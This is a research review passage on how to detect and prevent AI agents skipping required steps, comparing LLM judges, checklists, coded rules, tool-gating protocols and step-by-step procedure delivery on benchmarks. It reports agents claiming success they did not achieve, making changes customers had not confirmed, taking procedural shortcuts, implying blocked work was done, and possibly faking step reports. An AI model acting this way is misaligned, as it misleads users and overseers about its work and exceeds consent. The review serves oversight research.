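Some of the validator's checks follow fixed rules, and the model cannot override them by marking its own version as passed. If the available evidence does not settle what an instruction means, the system leaves the question for a person. A procedure that passes gets the status "verified", which Li and colleagues define as having passed these checks, not as proof that it is correct.

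The omission test used 500 sound procedures, each with one essential step deleted. Each system had to identify the fault as one of four types and repair it. Two language models rated each repair from 0 to 2, and the table gives the average rescaled to 0–100.

| System | Named the fault as a missing step | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8% | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.4% | 38.9 |
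| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.6% | 39.0 |
| LabCompiler, using DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.0% | 39.1 |
| LabCompiler with a memory of corrected examples | 93.8% | 44.4 |

All of the systems were far better at naming the type of fault than at repairing it. Lessons drawn from 400 corrected procedures raised the score for naming the type to 93.8%, but the repair score stayed below half of the maximum. A system can also name the type correctly without identifying which step is missing.

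The loop itself helped very little with missing steps. In a separate test with 100 procedures for each type of fault, repeated rounds raised the repair score from 38.1 to 39.8 for missing steps and from 53.2 to 63.6 for steps that contradicted each other. This is probably because the validator compares each proposal with the original. It can find two contradictory steps in the original, but a deleted step is in neither the original nor the proposal. To restore it, the model has to infer the gap from the remaining steps or from knowledge of similar procedures.

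## Whether language models can notice what is missing

An airline with no written rules or process model could give each finished trace to a language model and ask whether anything is missing. Researchers call a model in this role a *judge*. A judge can read the customer's messages as well as the tool calls, and the developer doesn't need to learn temporal logic to use one. But models are much better at finding errors in the steps that are present than at noticing missing ones, and their results depend heavily on exactly what the developer asks.

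### Missing lines in a document

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested a very simple version of the task. They gave models an original document and a copy with some lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub, with about 10% of each removed. The score, F1, falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists one that is still there:

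```text
F1 = 2 x lines correctly listed / (all lines listed + all lines deleted)
```

If a poem lacks 10 lines and the model lists 8, of which 6 are right, F1 is 12/18, or 67%.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
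| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

A short program that compares the two documents could solve every task. Models were far better at finding added lines than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues added lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. The added lines came from Harry Potter, though, so they would have stood out more than ordinary extra lines.

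Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavy deletion leaves long gaps, which a model can fill by copying a continuous passage, while light deletion scatters short gaps through the text. The way F1 is calculated may also explain part of the pattern. If a model finds 80% of the deleted lines and wrongly lists five others, its F1 is 70% when 10 lines are missing and 86% when 100 are. Under either explanation, a long trace with one skipped lookup resembles the harder case, in which few lines are missing.

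Fu and colleagues attribute this difficulty to *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. To test this explanation, they inserted the marker "missing line" at each deletion. Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

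This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because markers would help any reader, whatever its mechanism. Claude also scored only 64.9% on code changes even with every gap marked, so difficulty attending to gaps can't explain all of its errors.

There seem to be no published AbsenceBench scores for 2026 models. Later studies have tested some newer models on related tasks, including one that is much closer than AbsenceBench to checking an agent's work.

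### Missing facts in clinical notes

AI scribes are programs that draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models acting as judges can use the transcript to find facts that these notes leave out. The researchers sell evaluation software and designed one of the methods they recommend.

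They first needed notes that they knew to be complete. Notes written by clinicians would not do, because all 98 that they audited differed from their own transcripts in some material way. They therefore built the test as follows:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and other models audited the list.
2. The researchers used the list to repair the existing note.
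3. They deleted one fact from the repaired note.
4. A panel of models checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally.

Only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed the last check. The others often failed because the note still contained the fact somewhere else. The researchers also deliberately removed some facts only partially. The main test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 complete notes.

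Fox and colleagues scored judges in two ways. *Paired discrimination* measures how often a judge gives a faulty note a lower score than the complete version of that note, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In actual use, a judge has no complete version for comparison, so they also measured how often judges flagged faulty notes, and how often they flagged complete ones, when shown one note at a time.

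The eight ordinary designs tested varied in whether the judge checked completeness as well as accuracy, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The design with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, so its flags barely distinguished the two.

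The gap was similar with judges from Google's Gemini family. Two of the designs scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered statements, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges that assessed whether medical chatbots' answers were complete. Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time. A reviewer who follows the judge can therefore end up looking for the wrong omission, even when the verdict is correct.

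### What each remedy recovered

Fox and colleagues tried five remedies that left the basic question unchanged, and separately gave the judge more room to reason.

| Remedy | Change in paired discrimination on omissions |
|---|---|
| Check completeness as well as accuracy | +0.05 on average |
| Give a score from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict | +0.05 on average |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | +0.04 on average |
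| Add an instruction to report omissions | +0.05 |
| Let a program rewrite the prompt | −0.02 and +0.00 in two trials on new notes |
| Allow more reasoning | +0.10 for a plain prompt, +0.01 for a carefully engineered one |

Most of these gains were of little use for judging single notes. Asking about completeness, for instance, made judges flag more of the faulty notes but also more of the complete ones. The instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without adding false alarms, but the judge was already flagging 12.1% of complete notes.

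Two other methods worked better, and both replaced the question "is anything missing?" with questions about particular facts. The first is a pipeline of separate model calls that lists the facts in the transcript, grades their importance, checks whether each one is in the note, and flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second lists and checks the facts in a single call. Its prompt came from an automatic search that had seemed to fail because it gave the judge no room to carry out the prompt's procedure.

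| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge, eight calls | 42.3% | 32.1% | $0.035 |
| Engineered prompt with eight examples | 8.4% | 2.7% | $0.005 |
| Pipeline with one verdict per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single call that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The pipeline costs ten times as much as the single call, but its flag identifies the missing fact, while the single call returns only a score. The pipeline's cost falls to $0.14 when several notes share one list of facts.

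Both methods still missed most omissions. When another part of the note repeated the deleted fact, the pipeline caught none of the 57 cases and the single call caught four. These notes could still be considered deficient, because in most of them the surviving mention was under a different heading, where a doctor might not look for it.

The pipeline also resembles the way the researchers built the test, which could have given it an advantage. A simpler method with its own prompts and its own list of facts had a similar paired score, so the resemblance probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the simpler method was useless in practice because it checked about 62 facts per consultation, many of them trivial, and flagged 98.7% of complete notes.

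On 261 notes from real AI scribes, the false alarm rate rose to 22.4% for the pipeline and 44.2% for the single call. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because nobody had checked that the supposedly sound notes were complete. With a stricter threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with a known omission and 5.2% of the others. An organisation would have to reset that threshold using its own documents.

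### Why a list of named items helps

A further experiment separated the effect of having a list of facts from the effect of judging each fact individually. An ordinary judge had a paired score of 0.570 on omissions. Giving it the pipeline's list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. A pipeline that used a similar list and gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.786. The list therefore accounted for about a third of the gain, and the separate verdicts for the rest.

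The airline could apply this to the run in which the agent never looked up the booking. Every entry in that trace looks reasonable, so an open question gives the judge nothing in particular to examine. A checklist for runs that contain a cancellation tells it what to search for:

| Question | Answer | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Did `get_reservation` return booking `K7QM2X` before the cancellation? | No | None |
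| Did the customer agree to the cancellation beforehand? | Yes | Entries 2 and 3 |
| Did `send_notice` run for `K7QM2X` after the cancellation? | Yes | Entries 6 and 7 |

Failing to find the call answers the first question. The airline should also require an entry number for every "yes", so that software can confirm that the entry exists and is the right kind.

A single "no" should be enough to flag the run, because averaging the answers hides omissions when the list is long. One missing item out of 38 lowers the average by less than three percentage points. In part of Fox and colleagues' test, flagging a note when any critical fact was absent caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while flagging a note when its average fell below a threshold caught 7.6% at the same false alarm rate.

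Answering the first and third questions takes less compute with code than with a model, but the second may require a model to interpret the customer's reply.

A checklist of required items also cannot detect unwanted extras. The pipeline's paired score on added or altered statements was 0.661, lower than that of any of the eight ordinary designs, because inventing a fact does not remove any fact on the list. An agent that completed all three required items and also cancelled a second booking would pass the airline's checklist.

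### Judges with a written procedure

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on traces very similar to the airline's. A simulated support desk had a written procedure that required the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility before paying a refund. A program produced 100 correct runs and 300 with a single fault each. In 50 of the faulty runs, the agent paid the refund without checking eligibility.

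| Checker | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight coded rules | 66.7% | 0% |
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only the request and final reply | 61.3% | 33% |
| Same model, sees the whole trace and checks each step | 85.7% | 0% |
| Same model, majority of three step-by-step checks | 84.3% | 1% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, checks each step | 99.0% | 100% |

The 61.3% for the judge that was given only the reply is misleading. Skipping the eligibility check did not change the reply, so the judge read the same text for the faulty and correct runs and could not flag the faulty one without also flagging the correct one.

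When the same model checked each step, it found every skipped eligibility check. This result is much better than those on clinical notes, probably because the procedure already named the steps and the traces had only about six steps each. In some runs, the refund in the trace also did not match the amount in the reply, which gave the model a second clue.

The coded rules caught every skipped eligibility check too. But they missed all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, because no rule required reading the policy. The judge caught all 50. A model can therefore catch a skipped step that no coded rule covers, if the written procedure mentions that step. Mohammadi later added a rule on the order of tools, which also caught all 50. But it flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed, so it may have been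 too strict.

The judge raised no false alarms on the 100 correct runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 50 of every 1,000 runs were faulty, the judge would raise about 43 correct alarms and 34 false ones. The rules also raised no false alarms, but that result is even less informative because Mohammadi designed the correct runs to satisfy them.

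Coded rules always return the same verdict on the same trace, while Fox and colleagues' eight ordinary designs gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. Separate verdicts also made the scores steadier. Over three runs, the paired score varied by 0.03 for the two-stage pipeline and by 0.12 for the best ordinary design.

A judge can also fail because of the software that prepares its input. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026), a program that converted traces to text dropped every structured tool call, which left 53 of 60 steps blank. The judges' answers did not identify the missing calls. An airline should therefore use code to check that every tool call in the log reaches the judge.

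### Misleading closing statements

An agent may skip the main action and then claim to have done it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success*. Of 1,730 failed runs on τ²-bench by models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 616 ended in false success. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

Advani tested whether five judge models could separate these runs from real successes, using AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a random false success a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Chance is again 0.5. The judges treated confident closing messages as signs of completion whether or not the action had happened. Removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640, the best result for any judge.

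Three much simpler detectors did better. Two used weighted counts of words and word pairs, and the third was DeBERTa, a small language model that Advani trained for the task. A second benchmark, AppWorld, contains no closing messages, so the detectors there used sequences of software calls to separate false successes from failures that the agent admitted.

| Detector | τ²-bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
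| Best judge | 0.640 | 0.537 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.849 | 0.915 |
| Word counts with decision trees | 0.825 | 0.953 |
| DeBERTa | 0.827 | 0.923 |

The decision-tree detector takes about 1 millisecond per run, while a judge takes about 4 seconds. But the detectors learn patterns that tend to accompany false success and do not check whether the action took place. On τ²-bench, their scores fell to about 0.7 or below when Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse.

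Advani also reports that people who reviewed the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would find 72% of false successes using the decision-tree detector's ranking and only 13% using the best judge's. This comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes were much more common in its test. The precision figures imply that they made up about 7% of runs in the detector's test and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could therefore have caught only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs.

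One prompt included a five-point checklist, with questions such as whether the agent had made all required tool calls, but it did not improve Claude's score. The checklist did not list specific calls, and the judge gave only one overall verdict. Adding the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help much either; the best score was 0.632. Advani had told the judges to output only the verdict, so models without built-in reasoning could not work through the list in writing first. Mohammadi's judge, however, wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

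If the airline agent claims to have cancelled a flight, software can check this more directly by searching the trace for a successful `cancel_reservation` result with the right booking code.

### What the checklist leaves out

A checklist, like a set of coded rules, cannot reveal a skipped step that its author forgot to include. This risk remains when a model writes the checklist. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and asked which words met a simple condition, such as containing a double letter. Models were better at judging words one at a time than at listing all the words that met the condition. For Qwen2.5 models without extra reasoning, F1 on the full set rose from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.48 for the largest, compared with 0.60 to 0.77 for single judgements.

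Asking another model to review the list is not a reliable fix. Chen and colleagues planted errors in such lists and found that models detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct lists, the detection rate was 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for omissions. The rate for omissions was not clearly different from zero.

When a compact rule defined the set, models did better if they wrote the condition as code instead of listing the matching words, scoring about 0.99. Reasoning also reduced GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.259 to 0.008. But when models had to work out the requirements from a description and write tests for a program, reasoning did not help GPT-5.1 and only partly helped Claude Opus.

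Listing what a document states seems to be easier than noticing what it leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested their extraction method on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on lists written by people. That count excludes three consultations whose extracted lists failed an audit. A model could probably turn a clear cancellation policy into a nearly complete checklist, but a person who knows the procedure should still look for steps missing from the policy.

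## Preventing a skip by offering only the permitted next step

One way to prevent a skipped step is to leave the cancellation tool off the model's list until the agent has looked up the booking and the customer has agreed. A checklist applied to a finished trace can show that the agent never looked up the booking, but only after the agent has cancelled the flight. A guard can block the faulty call before it runs, but the model can still choose the cancellation tool, and when Elkoussy and Perez blocked calls this way, most of their models gave fewer correct answers.

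### Typestate and session types

This idea comes from research on programming languages. *Typestate*, which Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini described in 1986, makes the operations available on an object depend on its current state. For example, a program can read from a file only while the file is open, so a compiler can reject code that reads a file before opening it. *Session types*, which Kohei Honda and others developed from the 1990s, describe the order of messages in a conversation, such as "send an integer, receive a Boolean, end". A type checker then tests whether each party's code follows that order.

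Both methods assume that every party is a program whose code a checker can examine. That doesn't work for a language model, because no checker can establish in advance which tool it will call. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), an open-source Python library, therefore enforces the order while the agent runs. The developer writes each tool as a function and marks the state in which it is available and the state it leads to. The library then assembles these marks into a protocol.

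### The airline procedure as a protocol

In Concordat, a protocol has five parts:

```text
S         a finite set of states
A         a finite set of actions
s0        the initial state
F         the final states
δ(s, a)   the states that action a can lead to from state s
```

The actions allowed in a state are those for which δ gives a next state. The airline's procedure could look like this, with START as the initial state:

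| State | Allowed action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| START | `get_reservation` | LOOKED UP if it finds the booking, otherwise START |
| LOOKED UP | `get_reservation` | LOOKED UP if it finds the booking, otherwise START |
| LOOKED UP | `ask_customer` | CONFIRMED on a yes, DECLINED on a no |
| CONFIRMED | `cancel_reservation` | CANCELLED |
| CANCELLED | `send_notice` | NOTIFIED |
| DECLINED | None | Final state |
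| NOTIFIED | None | Final state |

The second row lets the agent repeat the lookup if the customer misread her booking code. Concordat calls `ask_customer` a human step. The model can request it, but only a function that the application supplies can return the answer. The airline could connect that function to a confirmation button.

The library checks five conditions when the developer defines the protocol, and rejects it if any of them fails:

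| Condition | A fault it would catch |
|---|---|
| There is at least one final state | Nothing marks the end of a cancellation |
| Final states allow no actions | The agent can still cancel in DECLINED |
| Every allowed action leads to at least one state | `send_notice` has no next state |
| Every state is reachable from the initial state | No action leads to a state called REFUNDED |
| Every state can reach a final state | The only action in a state called PENDING leads back to PENDING |

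These conditions only find faults in the diagram. If the developer forgot `ask_customer` and let the agent cancel straight after the lookup, the procedure would be wrong, but the protocol could still satisfy all five. The last condition requires only that a route to the end exists. A customer whose code never matches a booking would still stay in START, so the airline should add a transfer to a person as another way to finish.

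Like the simple precedence rule, the protocol does not record which booking each action concerned, so the agent could look up one booking and cancel another. The airline could prevent this by storing the booking from the lookup and removing the booking code from the cancellation tool's arguments. The agent could then cancel only the booking it had looked up.

Withholding tools cannot make the agent act, either. In the CANCELLED state, `send_notice` is the only tool available, but the model can write a closing message instead of calling it. The software can detect that the session has stopped outside a final state and send the notice itself.

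Concordat also checks agents that extend an existing one. Suppose a team adds a tool for returning customers that jumps from START to CONFIRMED. The library compares the possible runs of the new agent with those of the original, rejects the new agent, and reports the steps that the shortcut misses. The check would catch the same kind of shortcut that Agentproof finds in a workflow graph, but it relies on names. If the team added a tool called `void_ticket` that cancelled the flight and left the agent in LOOKED UP, the check would accept it, because the original protocol has no action of that name and the state does not change.

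### What the model receives on each turn

Before each turn, Concordat finds the actions allowed in the current state and sends the model only those tools. This resembles masking tokens, but with whole tools. In START, the model receives only `get_reservation`, so the faulty airline run could not happen. If the model writes a call to `cancel_reservation` anyway, the library returns an error before the tool's code runs. Concordat also turns off parallel calls, so the agent cannot send the lookup and the cancellation together.

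A changing list of tools can confuse a model. In Sikaroudi's first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. The system prompt now explains that tools appear step by step, and each tool result ends with the actions available next.

An airline using the Model Context Protocol would have to filter the list of tools in the agent's own software, because the server's list has to stay the same whatever the agent has done.

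### A test with impatient customers

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, whose policy requires an explicit yes before any change to the database. The test protocol was simpler than the one above and had two main states:

```text
CHATTING     lookup tools only
CONFIRMED    lookup tools, and tools that change the database
```

A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moves the session to CONFIRMED, and any other customer message moves it back. The protocol does not require a lookup, so the test covers skipped confirmations but not skipped lookups.

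When the simulated customers cooperated, the standard agent with Claude Haiku 5.5 made every change directly after an explicit yes. Sikaroudi then told the customers to push back the first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, with replies such as "just do it and stop asking". They said yes only if the agent asked again, so it could still complete every task by asking twice.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
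|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zeros are partly a result of the test's design, because the gate and the metric use the same definition of a yes, so a working gate could only score zero. The standard agent's violations are better evidence. Sikaroudi read the customer message that preceded each of 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or had confirmed nothing, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

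A keyword is also a poor test of consent, because "yes, but not that one" would pass. After a match, the session stays in CONFIRMED until the customer's next message, so the agent could describe one change, get a yes, and make a different one. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. If the button showed the booking and the refund, the software could tie the customer's yes to that cancellation alone.

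The benchmark's score missed most of the violations. In the first of three Haiku runs under pressure, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks, and eight of those still received full reward because the database ended in the expected state. Some violations did real damage. In one gpt-4.1 task, a customer asked the standard agent to downgrade a family's flights and then refused to confirm, but the agent made a new booking that nobody had asked for.

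Task success did not differ significantly for either model (p = 0.17 for Haiku and 0.80 for gpt-4.1), but the test was too small to rule out a substantial drop with Concordat. For Haiku, a rough 95% interval runs from 12 percentage points worse with Concordat to 1 point better. The standard agent passed 13 Haiku runs that the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent transferred the customer to a person after repeated refusals, while the standard agent broke the rule.

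Sikaroudi therefore added instructions for the Concordat agent to restate the change and ask again. With gpt-4.1, it then transferred seven customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. But the model had also changed, so the instructions might not have caused the improvement.

### Giving the agent one instruction at a time

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, withheld instructions instead of tools. A Model Context Protocol server holds the procedure and gives the agent the first step. The agent carries it out and reports the result in a field called `step_output`, and the server then releases the next step. The usual alternative is to put the whole procedure in the system prompt.

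They compared the two methods on SOP-Bench, a benchmark with more than 2,000 tasks based on standard operating procedures (SOPs) written by experts. The tasks include classifying dangerous goods and registering patients. The tools return prepared results. Four open models completed 15,475 trials on 13 procedures. They left one procedure out of the main analysis because it had too many branches to score reliably.

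A trial counted as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools.

| Model | Followed procedure: whole prompt | Followed procedure: step by step | Correct and followed: whole prompt | Correct and followed: step by step | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 points |
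| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 points |

When the prompt contained the whole procedure, between 2.1% and 4.5% of trials reached the correct answer without following it. Delivering the procedure one step at a time cut this to between 0.2% and 0.3%. The problem was worst in a procedure for checking whether a business is genuine, where 31% to 49% of correct answers came from trials that had not followed the procedure. Delivering one step at a time cut that share to between 0% and 8%.

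Ministral, the smallest model, gave correct answers that followed the procedure 6.5 points more often. Its overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance, so most of the gain came from replacing shortcuts with answers that followed the procedure.

The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of overall accuracy. DeepSeek's whole decline came from losing correct answers that it had reached by skipping steps, since its correct answers that followed the procedure did not become less common. For GLM 5 and Kimi, losing these shortcuts accounts for only about half of the decline or less.

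The results also depended heavily on the procedure. Averaged over the four models, the share of answers that were correct and followed the procedure rose by 39.8 points for a procedure on detecting faked web traffic but fell by 21.6 points for one on classifying videos. The biggest losses came in procedures with many branches, where an agent that has only the current step cannot look ahead.

The agent also cannot work around a mistake in the procedure. In a pilot, the customer service procedure checked whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved, and step-by-step delivery scored 14 points lower than giving the agent the whole prompt at once. Reversing the order of the checks reduced the gap to 4 points. Schabert and Peters found such faults by reading step records from the same tasks they later used for the evaluation, which may have favoured step-by-step delivery.

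The method also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the model had to process the conversation again at each new step. Caching the repeated text would reduce the cost.

### Step records without the work

Requiring a run to call only half of the expected tools is a lenient standard. The airline run without a lookup would count as following the procedure, because it used two of the three expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, adherence was lower with step-by-step delivery for two models, falling from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi.

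These declines may overstate the problem. SOP-Bench does not list the tools that each task requires, so the stricter measure may penalise an agent that correctly stopped early or took another branch. Schabert and Peters tried several ways of working out the required tools, and the results for the larger models depended on the method.

Even so, a completed step record does not prove that the agent did the work, because the server releases the next step when the agent reports that it has finished the current one. In the airline example, the agent could write "booking found, refund due 180" as its output for the first step without calling `get_reservation`, and the server would accept it. The record would be no better evidence than a `looked_up` field that the model sets to `true`. A safer server would release the next step only after finding the tool's own result in the trace.

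### Gates that cause omissions

If the software's record of the current state is wrong, a gate can block a step the agent should take, causing the omission it was meant to prevent. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measures how often this happens.

In their main test, a simulated user gives the agent a purchasing plan in which some steps depend on others. Over 44 turns, the user requests steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished steps again. A model turns the plan into a graph of steps and prerequisites. The software marks a step as done only when the agent has produced a valid receipt for it, regardless of what the agent's text claims.

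The researchers compared four ways of giving this information to the agent. A run succeeded only if the agent did every requested and permitted step exactly once, did nothing else, and repeated a step when the user explicitly ordered it. The table gives success rates for plans with 10 steps, without extra reasoning:

| What the agent receives | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| The plan and the conversation | 38% | 25% |
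| The same, plus an accurate checklist | 55% | 32% |
| The plan, the conversation and an instruction for each request, such as "blocked" or "execute now" | 84% | 68% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refuses forbidden steps | 98% | 98% |

As with Concordat, the gate itself accounts for part of the high score, since a program that attempted every request without judgement would score 99% with the same gate. Reasoning also narrowed the gap for Qwen3-235B, which scored 80% with only the plan and the conversation and 95% with the gate.

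Across 1,280 runs with Qwen3-235B behind the gate, the agent omitted 68 permitted steps. The gate had wrongly marked 35 of them as blocked, including 21 that the agent attempted correctly and the gate rejected. For another 17, the gate signaled that the step was permitted but the agent declined to take it. The agent attempted the remaining 16 with the wrong code or order number and failed.

All 35 wrongly blocked steps came from mistakes in the graph:

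- In 16 cases, the completion code for a prerequisite was missing, so the software could never mark the prerequisite as done.
- In 15 cases, the graph still required a step that the user had cancelled.
- In four cases, the graph had an invented prerequisite that made steps depend on each other in a circle.

The same could happen to the airline if it dropped a seat-release step from its procedure but left it in the protocol as a prerequisite for cancelling, since no agent could then cancel a flight. A program can detect all three kinds of mistake without knowing the correct graph, because each leaves a step that the agent can never reach. Zhang and colleagues wrote such a program, which flagged every run with a wrongly blocked step. For flagged runs, they suggest giving the agent instructions without enforcing them.

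Other errors came from matching the user's request to the wrong step. When another model reworded the requests, the software's matching accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%, but success behind the gate fell from 100% to 78%, because one wrong match is enough to make a long run fail. For example, the software matched "the major equipment acquisition" to the wrong equipment step and reported that the work was already done, so the agent skipped the step it should have taken. Agents with only the plan and the conversation did no worse with the new wording.

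An agent can also mislead the customer after a refusal. In one test with Qwen3.6-35B, the gate refused 86 attempts, and in 70 of them the agent's visible reply implied that the work was complete. The software did not report the refusal to the agent until the next turn. When it reported the refusal within the same turn, none of the replies in 89 refused attempts gave this false impression. An airline that withholds or blocks a cancellation should therefore notify the agent before the agent replies to the customer.

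Gates are less suitable when permission depends on a judgement. Zhang and colleagues also used PM-Bench, in which an agent must act when it notices cues during a simulated week. One version of the gate allowed an action only if a model judged that its cue had appeared. With Qwen3.6-35B, this gate blocked about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were correct. The agent's score fell to 0.55 out of 1, from 0.63 with no help. With an accurate list of its tasks and their cues, it scored 0.72. For the airline, this suggests that when a model doubts that the customer wants to cancel, asking her would be safer than withholding the cancellation tool.

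### Turning a written procedure into a protocol

Translating a written procedure into a protocol can introduce new errors. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, developed a compiler called ARTIC to do this. It works as follows:

1. A language model divides the procedure into steps and lists the data that each step reads and produces.
2. A program estimates how many branches and how much information each step involves, and the model splits up the difficult ones.
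3. A program checks that each step's inputs are available on every route that leads to it.
4. A model compares each part of the workflow with the original text.
5. Models work through invented cases using the text and the workflow separately. If the results differ, the compiler revises the workflow.

Ordinary code runs the workflow, decides which step comes next, and calls a model to carry out each one. A model therefore cannot skip ahead, but it can still do its step badly.

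One procedure for referring patients to a care programme required the referral to come from a qualifying source, but the first compiled version checked only that a referral existed. This error would let a patient through without a required check, and the workflow would appear to have run correctly. ARTIC found the error using a made-up referral from someone who did not qualify, for which the written procedure and the compiled workflow gave different results. The airline could make the same mistake by compiling "the customer agrees to the cancellation" into a check that the conversation contains a yes.

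On 488 tasks from 11 procedures, ten of them from SOP-Bench, ARTIC raised the average share of correct results from 56% to 84% across three models. Without the steps that compare the workflow with the text, performance was 16 points lower. The workflows were also more consistent. In the medical procedure, they gave the correct result in all ten runs for about 72% of cases, compared with 16% when the agent followed the text. Xu and colleagues scored only the final output, though, so these figures do not show directly whether the agents carried out every step.

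Scoring only the output can penalise an agent for following the procedure. In the warehouse inspection tasks, Qwen3-235B got 80% right from the text but 50% with the compiled workflow. Xu and colleagues attribute the generally low scores on these tasks to steps that need judgement. But Schabert and Peters had excluded the same procedure from their study because one of its tools was faulty. The tool checked for a barcode match by testing whether an order number was even, and its result was wrong in 41% of cases. In their trials, an agent with the whole procedure scored higher because it ignored the tool and read the answer from the input. This may also explain why Qwen3-235B did better with the text in Xu and colleagues' test.

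A model can also compile the same policy into different rules each time. Zhang and colleagues used a model to turn τ²-bench's airline policy into 16 rules for a gate, then corrected the rules using the benchmark's reference solutions. With the gate, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and no change that broke the rules went through. Qwen3.6-35B did not improve measurably, because it rarely attempted changes that the rules could catch.

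The corrected rules blocked only one of 55 changes in an older set of reference solutions, and that change broke the policy. When a model compiled the policy again using the uncorrected rule format, the new rules blocked 14 of the 55. The format caused three of the additional refusals, and the rest came from a stricter reading of the rules on basic economy tickets.

An airline has no reference solutions, but it has records of past cancellations. Before using a new protocol, it could replay cancellations that its staff had reviewed and approved. Any cancellation the protocol blocked would point to an error in the protocol or a mistake the reviewers missed. The airline should also test cases that ought to fail, such as a cancellation without a lookup, because a protocol that allows everything would pass the replay.
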